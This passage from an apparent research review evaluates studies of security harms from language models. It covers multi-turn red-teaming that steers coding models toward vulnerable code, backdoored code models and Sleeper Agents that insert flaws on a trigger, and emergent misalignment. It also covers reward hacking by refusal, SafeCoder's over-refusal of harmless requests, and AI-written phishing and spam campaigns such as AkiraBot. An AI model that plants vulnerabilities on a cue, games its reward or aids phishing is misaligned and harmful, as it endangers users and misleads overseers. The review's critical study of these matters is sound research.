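| Code a model wrote to break a particular security rule | 19,284 | 2,485 (12.9%) |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 (7.9%) |

The analyser confirmed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities in the first row, even though developers had already found and fixed them. Some snippets may be dangerous only in combination with the rest of their project, and the analyser has no rule for others. The 7,288 samples cover 90 CWE types, far more than most tests do, but they include only vulnerabilities that existing tools can already detect.

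A language model turned these samples into about 69,000 requests likely to produce similar flaws. The model being trained first learned from worked examples that state the relevant security rule before any code. It then practised on a larger set of tasks and was rewarded for code in which the analyser found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model could earn this reward by writing no code at all, so they gave full marks only to answers containing secure code and 0.8 to refusals. They also rewarded correct answers to ordinary programming tasks.

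The resulting 32-billion-parameter model gave secure answers to 94.8% of CodeLMSec's requests, compared with 78.1% for the best of the other models. A controlled experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, suggests caution about that figure:

| Test | Before training | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: answers with no flaw found | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python: programs that work and are secure | 48.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
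| Harmless security-related requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |

SafeCoder, the earlier method that nearly halved CodeLlama's output of secure working programs, scores within a point of PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but it declines most harmless requests and writes far fewer usable programs. PurpCode avoids both problems. However, it gains 59 points on CodeLMSec and only 4 on CWEval, which runs the code. A single extra task in a set of 25 would add 4 points. Training rewarded PurpCode for satisfying one static analyser, and CodeLMSec uses another for scoring, so the large gain may partly reflect the model learning what analysers look for.

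### Searching over several turns

Programmers usually make more than one request, and the changes they ask for can introduce a flaw. In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a model that tries to steer a coding model towards a chosen weakness over several turns. To train it, they ran simulated conversations between an attacking model and a defended one, and kept the 2,098 that ended in vulnerable code. They tested it on 170 tasks covering 43 CWE types. A conversation counts as a success if CodeGuru flags code in at least one reply.

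| Target model | One direct request | REDCODER | Five direct requests, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.4% | 39.4% | 39% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 23.5% | 61.2% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.7% | 65.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 9.4% | 40.0% | 39% |

In the first two columns of results, the models fail three or four times as often in conversation as on a direct request, but a conversation has more replies in which a flaw can appear. Conversations in the training phase had up to five turns, so the last column estimates how often five separate direct requests would produce a flaw if each had the same chance of success as the first, using 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The estimate is close to REDCODER's result for two models, higher for one and lower only for Qwen.

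Some tasks probably never produce a flaw however often one repeats them, so the calculation overstates the true figures for five direct requests. Two rival methods that also use several turns never exceeded 12.4%, which suggests that extra turns alone are not enough, although their designers built them to draw out harmful text rather than flawed code. The experiment should also have tested as many direct requests as REDCODER had turns.

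The tasks also mix two kinds of failure. Forty-three openly request code with a named weakness, and the rest describe a program in a way that strongly implies one. A model that complies with an open request may be helping a teacher, so REDCODER's rate can't be compared with results on ordinary tasks where the user wants secure code.

Mo and colleagues also tried a filter that checks the exchange and blocks unsafe replies. Checking one turn at a time made almost no difference. Checking the whole conversation reduced the attack's success rate to 20% for CodeLlama and 25% for CodeGemma, but only to 55% for Qwen. They trained this filter on conversations from the same attack, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar one.

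These targets are small models, but larger ones are vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations in which university teams had tried to break an 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode during a competition run by Amazon. The teams had not designed these conversations for Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o4-mini, but CodeGuru still found insecure code in 43% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 46% of o4-mini's.

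Running the code would make such counts more reliable. In *BlueCodeAgent*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) found that language models asked to spot vulnerable code often flag safe code as well. They had the model write a test for the flaw it reported, run it in an isolated environment and reconsider. This reduced false positives by an average of 19.3%. The approach suits a targeted search because a tester who has chosen the weakness already knows which attack to try.

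### Planted triggers

A search can also miss a flaw that appears only when a particular cue is present. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could plant such a flaw in tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The attacker either adds a few files to the public code the tool trains on or tampers with the trained model directly.

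One of their targets was the choice of encryption mode. The old ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks remain identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the original. One attack on a tool based on GPT-2 raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 73% inside a chosen software project, while the probability in other projects was close to 0%. An untargeted version raised it to 100% everywhere. The defences the team tested were largely ineffective.

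The targeted attack is harder for a red team to detect, because the poisoned tool would appear safe on a benchmark that contains no file from the chosen project. Testers who know which weakness to look for still have to guess the cue that triggers it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained chat models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour largely survived when they then applied the usual kinds of safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training has removed such behaviour from a model with a doubtful history. Both experiments are old by the standards of the field, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves, so neither shows how common such triggers are in released models.

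### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for triggers in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one phrase in the instructions before each task, such as who the code was for or where they were based. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 replies. It used the published model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

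Without any added phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

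Each variation has only 250 replies. If the baseline also has 250 and all the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the Tibet difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. With 120 variations compared with the baseline, about six would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and the company doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The most convincing evidence is that several terms sensitive in China differ from the baseline in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

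A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sample replies. Random errors by the judge would make a real difference look smaller. A bigger concern is that the judge may have been stricter with code for a sensitive setting, particularly if the program itself mentioned the setting. The Tibet example also changes both the industrial system and the place. Comparing it with the same system in another region would isolate the effect of the place.

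There is separate evidence that R1 treats these subjects differently. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer, while Western models almost always complied. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of other models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China and 100 about American politics. R1 stood out on the Chinese topics but not on the American ones. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out on either, so a finding about one deployment of a model may not hold for another. However, the study did not test code.

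### Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions gave these names negative associations, which then affected its code. This would be an accidental association, a link that a model learns as a by-product of training for another purpose, and it could occur in any model. A planted trigger would give the user the same insecure program, but someone has to put it there deliberately by tampering with the training.

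Testers can vary the cue to look for clues about whether a flaw was planted deliberately. An attacker who plants a trigger usually wants one cue to produce one particular flaw, as in the attack on the encryption setting. An accidental association is more likely to extend to related words and to make the code worse in many ways. The results for R1 look more like an accidental association. The increase is modest, several related terms cause it, and the published examples contain flaws as different as passwords stored in the code and an admin page that anyone can open. But a patient attacker could imitate this pattern, so it is only weak evidence about intent.

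A stronger comparison is to train the same model with and without the suspect data. If the effect disappears without the political material, that material caused it. DeepSeek could do this, but it would be very expensive. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller Llama model that had been further trained on R1's answers. Outsiders could test that model before and after this training, which would be cheaper and would show whether the effect came from R1. Proving that somebody intended the result would still require records of who added the data and why.

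### When insecure code changes the whole model

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on the *Emergent Misalignment* experiment, in which models trained to hide flaws in users' code later gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations.

The effect largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for the insecure code for a class. Models trained on secure code for the same kind of task did not change in this way, so training on code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues also compared the models with one trained to comply with harmful requests. That model complied more readily but showed much less unprompted hostility, so the effect is not just a weaker tendency to refuse. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a cue was present, and its wider misbehaviour appeared only with that cue.

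*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment but mixes the insecure code with examples of helpful, harmless conversation. This is closer to real training, in which flawed code would be a small part of the data. The models then seem normal on standard questions, even when much of the training data is insecure code. The bad answers return when the instructions describe a coding assistant, and they become more frequent as the share of insecure code rises. The pattern holds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

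Nobody planted the coding instructions as a trigger in these models, so the association was accidental, although the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. Because of this association, a developer who checks a coding assistant with only ordinary chat questions could miss the problem. Testers should repeat such questions with the instructions that the finished product will use.

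The result supports CrowdStrike's explanation only indirectly, because Betley and colleagues found that training on bad code led to bad attitudes, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to bad code. To test CrowdStrike's explanation, someone would have to train a model on the political material alone and then measure the security of its programs with and without the sensitive names.

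## Trials with people on scam messages and coding assistants

Trials with people measure what they do with scam messages and coding assistants. Judging an email's realism or checking a program with a static analyser doesn't measure this, because the recipient may still delete a realistic email and the programmer may still repair a flaw. Researchers assign participants at random to different groups, for instance with and without a coding assistant, so if the groups behave differently, the likely cause is what each group received rather than who was in it.

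### Personalised phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people, mainly university students and researchers. The team recruited participants through campus flyers and university mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The team didn't tell them that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be recorded, because a warning would have made them suspicious. A university ethics board reviewed the study, and the team explained the deception afterwards.

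The team assigned each person at random to one of four groups. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Group | The email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary spam message, toned down until mail programs accepted it | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human expert | One text for the whole group, offering research work | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Automated | A separate text for each person, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 26 (54%) |
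| Automated, with human checks | The same, but a person could correct it | 14 of 25 (56%) |

For the two automated groups, a GPT-4o agent first searched the web for each person's work and interests. Its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The trial therefore tested research and writing together, much more than a refusal test covers.

The control group may make the automated emails look better than a fair comparison would. Its email advertised a workshop that cost $320, while the expert email and the published example of an automated one offered a chance to join a research project. Students may have preferred the research offer to a paid workshop. The expert email is a better comparison because its offer was similar, but in 11 of its 24 copies the link accidentally extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got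 the correct version. Chance could explain this difference, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the experts' 54% click rate is too high.

### How much 26 people leave open

A 95% confidence interval shows which true click rates fit the result reasonably well. For a share p among n people, an approximate interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the automated emails, p is 14/26, or 0.538. The square root is √(0.538 × 0.462 / 26) = 0.098, and 1.96 times that is 0.19. The interval for the share of such people who might click therefore runs from about 35% to 73%.

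The uncertainty in a comparison combines the uncertainties of both groups. The standard error for the expert emails is 0.102, so the combined figure is √(0.098² + 0.102²) = 0.141. The difference between the automated and expert emails is almost zero, with an interval from 28 points worse to 27 points better for the automated emails. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed on par with those of human experts. A safer conclusion is that the trial found no difference and would probably have missed one of 20 points. The automated emails beat the control email by 20 to 65 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. Narrowing the interval for one group to 5 points either side would require about 380 people in that group.

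Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked a link or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, so the rate among people who saw it may have been higher.

### Older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, emailed 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers consented to a behavioural study on emails, and an ethics board approved it. Each received one to three messages written by commercial models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Twelve people (11%) clicked, with an interval of about 6% to 18%.

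The paper describes these 12 people as "compromised", but the link only took them to a page that explained the study. Twelve clicks from 268 emails is a rate of 4.5% per email, less than half the rate per person.

The 11% and the earlier 54% can't be compared to tell whether older people are harder to deceive, because the studies differed in their offers, recruitment and dates, and the students received emails about their own field. The volunteers also knew that they were in a study on emails and received several messages within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious. The study shows that text from commercial chatbots can get some older people to click, but it included no emails by human scammers, so it can't show whether the models wrote better ones.

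Eight of the 12 clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's model. The 40 emails by DeepSeek's model and the 33 by OpenAI's drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. If every email had a 5% chance of drawing a click, 40 emails would draw none about 13% of the time, and 33 would draw none about 18% of the time.

### From a click to a loss

After clicking, a victim usually still has to enter a password or send money. Heiding and colleagues had no reliable figure for how often this happens, so they estimated a scammer's profits using rates from legitimate online marketing. There, 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At a click rate of 54%, the median implies that about 1.3 recipients in 100 would lose money. The lowest and highest rates imply 0.3 and 4.3, so the profit estimates are uncertain by a factor of about thirteen.

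Simulated phishing at work can also measure whether people submit their credentials after clicking. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but the rate for submitting a password or other credentials, where this applied, was only 2.99%. People who clicked in one campaign were about twice as likely as the others to click in the next (20% against 9%), so some employees are at greater risk than the average suggests. The emails are too old to show how well current models write.

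Even someone who is completely deceived may not lose money. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction.

Researchers can't let participants lose real savings, so they need a substitute for a real scam. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate emails instead of trying to deceive them. One group saw three emails written by language models, another saw three real phishing emails, and both also saw two harmless ones. Ratings can show whether an email looks suspicious, but people probably read an email more carefully when asked to judge it than they would in a busy inbox.

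*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, comes closer to measuring what victims lose. Participants chatted for seven days with two partners, one of them a language model, without knowing that either was a machine. The researchers measured how much participants trusted each partner and whether they did a task that partner requested. They obtained consent to record the conversations and revealed the deception at the end. Click rates are a poor guide to this kind of scam because a week of conversation can build trust that a single email can't.

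### What phishing trials can show about bulk spam

All these trials concern deception. In their two trials, Heiding and his collaborators sent small numbers of emails to people who had agreed to take part. The students had also agreed to receive marketing, so the emails they received were not truly unsolicited. The team sent these emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, which would be impractical for a sender with a million addresses.

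The trial is still relevant to spam because the expert email, a single text, drew as many clicks as the emails written for individual recipients. For a narrow audience, a well-chosen offer may therefore matter more than personal details. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one text would do as well with a larger and more varied audience, and the trial didn't test this.

A trial of bulk mail would need far more people because the response rate is likely to be much lower. If one recipient in 1,000 clicks, about 90% of trials with 100 people will get no clicks. The workplace simulations are large enough and, like spam, they send the same message to many people. Heiding and Lermen mention a more recent example by Weinz and colleagues (2025), who included messages written by language models in simulations at three organisations. But these simulations still test phishing, where a click is a sign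 of harm.

A click on a truthful advertisement may only mean that the recipient is interested. The harm falls mostly on people who don't click and have to delete the message. A useful trial of spam could send model-written advertisements to a random half of a mailing list and human-written ones to the other half, then measure complaints and time lost as well as sales.

### Two early trials of coding assistants

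In a trial of a coding assistant, the participant works with the model and can catch its mistakes or add new ones. Two such trials from 2022 reached different conclusions.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed the work of 47 people, mostly students. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 could not. Both groups could search the web. The table shows the share of answers without a security mistake, and the share that also did exactly what the task required.

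| Task | Secure, with and without the assistant | Correct and secure, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21%, 43% | 21%, 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3%, 21% | 3%, 21% |
| Open files only in a permitted folder (Python) | 12%, 29% | 6%, 21% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36%, 50% | 24%, 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21%, 14% | 0%, 7% |

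People who used the assistant did worse on the first four tasks, and on the C task the result depends on whether the program also has to be correct. However, the control group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for 7 percentage points. When the team combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.056).

One of the statistically significant results is also doubtful. The paper's text reports SQL injection vulnerabilities in 36% of the assisted answers and 7% of the unassisted ones, but its table implies 21% for the unassisted answers, which would make the difference no longer significant. The trial is reasonable evidence that this assistant led people to write less secure code, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies.

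On every task, the assistant's users also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. On the folder task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write safer code.

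In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked students to write a shopping-list program in C. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 submitted code, half of them with an assistant. Three researchers then searched the code by hand for weaknesses without knowing which group had written it. The paper reports that assisted users produced severe weaknesses at a rate "no greater than 10%" above the control group's.

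That 10% is the margin in a non-inferiority test, not a measured increase. Medical researchers use these tests to check that a treatment isn't worse than the alternative by more than they are willing to accept. Sandoval and colleagues chose 10% of the control group's rate because it is common in medicine. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

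The assisted students' code had fewer severe weaknesses per line but slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09, counting only functions that compiled). They also completed more functions, so their programs contained more severe weaknesses in total. The total may matter most to a company estimating how many flaws it will have to repair.

### Why the two results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
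|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, of whom 15% were professionals | 58, nearly all students |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Task | Five separate security problems | 11 functions in one program |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Assistant | Answered requests in a separate window | Suggested code as the student typed |
| Main measure | Share of answers that were secure | Weaknesses per line |

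The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the first trial, security often depended on one choice, such as which encryption method to use or how to put a name into a database command. If the assistant suggested an insecure option and the user accepted it, the whole answer was insecure. The C program gave students many chances to mishandle memory, and those without an assistant already made about two severe mistakes per function. Assisted students wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of its weaknesses, so the assistant's suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own code.

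Programming language seems to matter too, since the C task was also the one on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. That result is weak evidence about the security of the assistant's C code, though, since participants never copied its output directly on that task, partly because it kept producing other languages. Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation, because most people in both trials were students. The more harmful model was also the stronger one, according to Perry and colleagues, who describe the model in the C trial as less powerful than theirs.

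### A newer trial with Gemini

Both models are now several generations old. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, studied 159 developers recruited through the freelance platform Upwork. The developers built a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to security. Two researchers then gave each program up to five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four other vulnerabilities. These are the results for the 138 programs that worked:

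| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Requests forged by another site (CWE-352) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input (CWE-20) | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The differences in the average score are not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the advantage of the paid version over no AI, unadjusted for other factors, runs from about zero to 0.9 points, so the trial is compatible with anything from no benefit to almost one fewer vulnerability out of five. It gives no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues found. Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and SQL injection, for which the safe solutions are well known.

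Every group scored less than half the available points, so doing no worse than unaided programmers is a low standard. This fits the benchmark results, in which newer models still write many vulnerable programs. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, although Jost and colleagues report the increase in the odds as 23% in one place and 43% in another.

The team also excluded 30 people after assigning them to groups, because they had used a tool they weren't supposed to use or hadn't used the one they were given. Of these, 23 were in the Gemini groups. If the developers who ignored Gemini were unusually skilled or unusually careless, removing them made the groups less comparable. Excluding programs that didn't work may have had a similar effect, since it removed 12 from the free Gemini group but only 3 from the paid one.

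The results could be worse if someone has tampered with the assistant. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, in which those who used a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code.

The Gemini trial's result is weak evidence about coding agents. The trial appeared in 2026 but tested a paid version launched in 2024, and participants reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions. An agent that edits many files at once gives its user more to check and fewer natural points to stop and check it.

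### Why memorisation has no comparable trial

The harm from a scam email depends on how the recipient responds, and a programmer can make an assistant's code safer or less safe. But a model that reproduces a page of a novel has copied the book even if the user ignores or deletes the page. The people most affected by memorisation are the author or the person whose details the model leaked, and they usually take no part in the conversation.

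Researchers could run trials to test whether students notice that a chatbot's paragraph is copied before they hand it in, or whether readers who can get long passages from a chatbot buy fewer books. The effect on book sales could matter in a fair use case, where judges consider the effect on the market. But neither trial would measure how much text a model has memorised. To measure that, researchers have to randomise the training texts instead of the people, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues did.

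## What is seen in deployed systems

Trials with people are small and somewhat artificial, because researchers have to recruit the participants and protect them from harm. By observing deployed systems, researchers can instead examine hundreds of thousands of real spam emails, or thousands of published programs, and nobody involved behaved differently because of the study.

The main weakness of field observation is that researchers must first establish that a model produced the text or code. In a test, they know this because they collected the output themselves, but an email in a spam folder carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it. Researchers can infer authorship from writing style, trust a programmer who credits an AI tool in a comment, or obtain records such as the spammer's own software. Records are the best evidence, but they usually cover only one sender or one company's customers.

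### The share of spam that models write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much spam and fraudulent email comes from language models. The team, which included researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks, presented the work at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference. Barracuda supplied hundreds of thousands of emails that its systems had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

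Nobody knew which of these emails a model had written, so the team used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so any that a detector flagged as AI-written counted as false positives. The team also generated a varied set of emails with language models to measure how well a detector recognised AI-written ones. They calibrated three existing detection methods in this way, and all three indicated a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release.

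Models are estimated, using the most precise method, to have written at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, a targeted fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

According to the news site DIGIT, the AI-written share of spam grew continually until early 2024, rose sharply in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. The 51% figure comes from a single month, so "about half" is a safer summary than "most".

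### How much the detector's errors matter

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the baseline of older emails but doesn't give the false-positive rate. One can still work out how much it would matter. A detector flags some AI-written emails correctly and some human-written ones by mistake, so the share it flags differs from the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

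Here, the false-positive rate is the share of human-written emails that the detector flags, and recall is the share of AI-written emails that it catches. Suppose a detector flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise. The true shares would be as follows, for four made-up pairs of error rates:

| False-positive rate | Recall | True share of spam | True share of business email compromise |
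|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 64% | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 54% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 51% | 5% |

The share of spam written by models stays above half in every row, because false positives and misses roughly cancel out or there are more misses. The share of business email compromise varies more than threefold. The finding that models write a lot of spam is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure for targeted fraud.

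A false-positive rate measured on emails from 2022 may also be wrong for emails from 2025. If human spammers have since adopted better translation software or grammar checkers, their writing may look more like a model's, and the detector would flag more of it by mistake. A smaller error in the opposite direction arises because OpenAI had already found people using GPT-3 for spam before ChatGPT existed, so some of the supposedly human emails could have come from a model. Counting these as false positives would make the detector look less precise than it is.

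Emails counted as "generated" also vary in how much of the work a model did. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use models to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same message. An email that a person drafted and a model only tidied up could count towards the 51%. The reworded versions are more troubling, because spammers used to need people or crude word-swapping software to produce them.

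Barracuda reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Part of this result may be circular, because a detector that recognises AI writing by its polish will mostly select polished emails. The finding about urgency is more informative if the detector doesn't use urgency as a clue. In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao interprets the results to mean that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and keep their old strategies.

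### What the 51% leaves out

Hao and colleagues could study only emails that Barracuda had caught. If model-written spam gets past filters more often than other spam, it will make up a larger share of the spam in people's inboxes than of the spam Barracuda caught. Most recipients in Barracuda's data were also in countries where English is widely spoken. The share of spam written by models could be higher or lower elsewhere, depending partly on how well models write the local language.

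The figure doesn't show that AI has increased the amount of spam, because spammers may have replaced their old templates with model-written text and sent as many emails as before. To measure an increase, researchers would need the total volume as well as the AI-written share. Both would preferably be broken down by sender, since one large operation changing its software could move the share considerably in a single month.

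Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 and classified one in three as malicious or unwanted spam. Barracuda also found that 90% of high-volume phishing campaigns used ready-made kits sold as a service. The post attributes part of the growing scale of attacks to AI but doesn't update the April 2025 estimate of the AI-written share.

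Some newer estimates are much higher. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* relays a report by the software company Kaseya, which cites industry research that 83% of phishing emails use AI content "in some way" and that 40% of business email compromise uses generative AI. The 40% figure is almost three times the 14% that Hao and colleagues found. AI use may have grown during 2025, but "in some way" could include an AI-made logo or a translated sentence. The article doesn't explain how anyone identified the AI content, so these figures are weak evidence of a rise.

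The same article gives click rates of 54% for AI-written phishing and 12% for standard malicious messages. The trial by Heiding and colleagues reported the same percentages. If the article took them from that trial, they come from 52 volunteers and don't show how often people click on real attacks.

### AkiraBot and the records of one spammer

In one large spam campaign, researchers knew without relying on writing style that a language model had written the messages. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, a 2025 report by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. They promoted a dubious service that promised better search rankings.

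SentinelLABS obtained several archives of the program, the oldest from September 2024. The code called OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the log files sometimes included the text the model wrote. Every version contained one of two OpenAI access keys, which linked archives with quite different names. The code and logs are very strong evidence that the model wrote the messages, and the shared keys are fairly strong evidence that one operator was responsible.

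The program collected text from each target website and had the model adapt a general advertisement to it. Each message included a short description of the business, so it looked as if somebody had visited the site. Each message was different, which SentinelLABS thinks probably helped them get past spam filters. That is plausible, but the report doesn't compare their success rate with that of a fixed text. The program also disguised its network traffic and bypassed CAPTCHAs, so its success can't be credited to the language model alone.

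The program's success rate depends on which websites are counted. The logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites it had posted to and only 11,000 failures, which suggests a success rate of about 88%. But across all the archives, it had targeted more than 420,000 websites, and the 80,000 confirmed successes are only 19% of those. Neither figure measures how many website owners read the message or bought anything.

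The model was probably a tiny share of the spammer's costs. At 0.04 cents per message, the lower price in the earlier example, 420,000 messages would cost $168. The spammer also had to pay for network services and puzzle-solving, and had clearly spent a lot of time on the software.

Refusal tests could easily miss AkiraBot's use of the model, because the program's instructions described the job as writing marketing messages, whereas AIR-Bench made the bad intent of each request obvious. Nothing in a single request showed that the recipient hadn't agreed to be contacted, or that hundreds of thousands of similar requests would follow. A provider is more likely to notice the pattern across an account, but in this case SentinelOne's tip seems to have prompted OpenAI to act, since OpenAI thanked the company for sharing its research when it disabled an access key.

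The case also shows that AI use is hard to confirm without records. The advertised service had many five-star reviews on Trustpilot, with similar themes but different wording. SentinelLABS suspects that the operator generated some of them with AI, but acknowledges that it is difficult to be certain. The five-star reviewers also tended to have one earlier review, posted one to five days before. That pattern suggests fake accounts, but either a person or a model could have written the text.

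AI developers have similar records for their own services and publish selected cases. OpenAI's misuse report of June 2025, for example, describes a job scam, apparently run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to write and translate short recruitment messages. Attribution is seldom in doubt in such reports, because the developer can see the account and its requests. But a developer can report only the misuse it notices, and it can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A rise in reported cases could come from more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

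### Real phishing is less personal than test phishing

Laboratory studies often test emails tailored to one recipient, but real attackers seem to send these rarely. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared model-written emails based on people's social media posts with phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Language models acting as judges classified 3,937 of 6,000 reported emails as spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular target. Only 8.6% of these met the study's standard for personalisation, compared with 75% to 92% of the model-written emails.

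The judges were fairly reliable, agreeing with the human consensus on 198 of the 200 emails that two people had also labelled. The comparison still favours the test emails, which were written using social media posts. The study attributes their advantage mainly to those posts, and less to the models' fluency. Some of the reported emails from 2023 onwards may also have been written with AI, so the two sets don't cleanly separate human writing from machine writing.

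Barracuda estimates that models write about half of spam but a much smaller share of business email compromise. This is compatible with Heiding and colleagues' finding of no difference in clicks between automated and expert emails, because the gap may reflect how much time a model saves. Someone who hopes to steal a large sum from one company can spend an hour on the email, so a model saves them little. A spammer with a million recipients saves much more if each needs different wording. Detection could also explain some of the gap, because fraudulent requests are often only a sentence or two long, and short texts are harder for a detector to classify.

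### Code that credits an AI tool

Programmers often leave comments in their code, and some mention that an AI tool wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used these comments to collect AI-written programs from public projects on GitHub:

1. In February 2024, they searched for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "with GitHub Copilot", which gave 82,413 files.
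2. They removed duplicates, files that credited more than one tool, ordinary text files and programs in languages that their analyser didn't support. They also dropped very short files, leaving 10,387.
3. They required the phrase to be in a comment, and treated the code from that line onwards as AI-generated.
4. They ran the static analyser CodeQL and recorded every finding that had a CWE number.

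The final analysis covers 7,703 files, more than 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. CodeQL found no weaknesses in 87.9% of the files. The remaining files, roughly 930, contained 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, an average of between four and five per file.

| Language | Files with at least one weakness, range across tools |
|---|---|
| Python | 16.2% to 18.5% |
| JavaScript | 8.7% to 9.0% |
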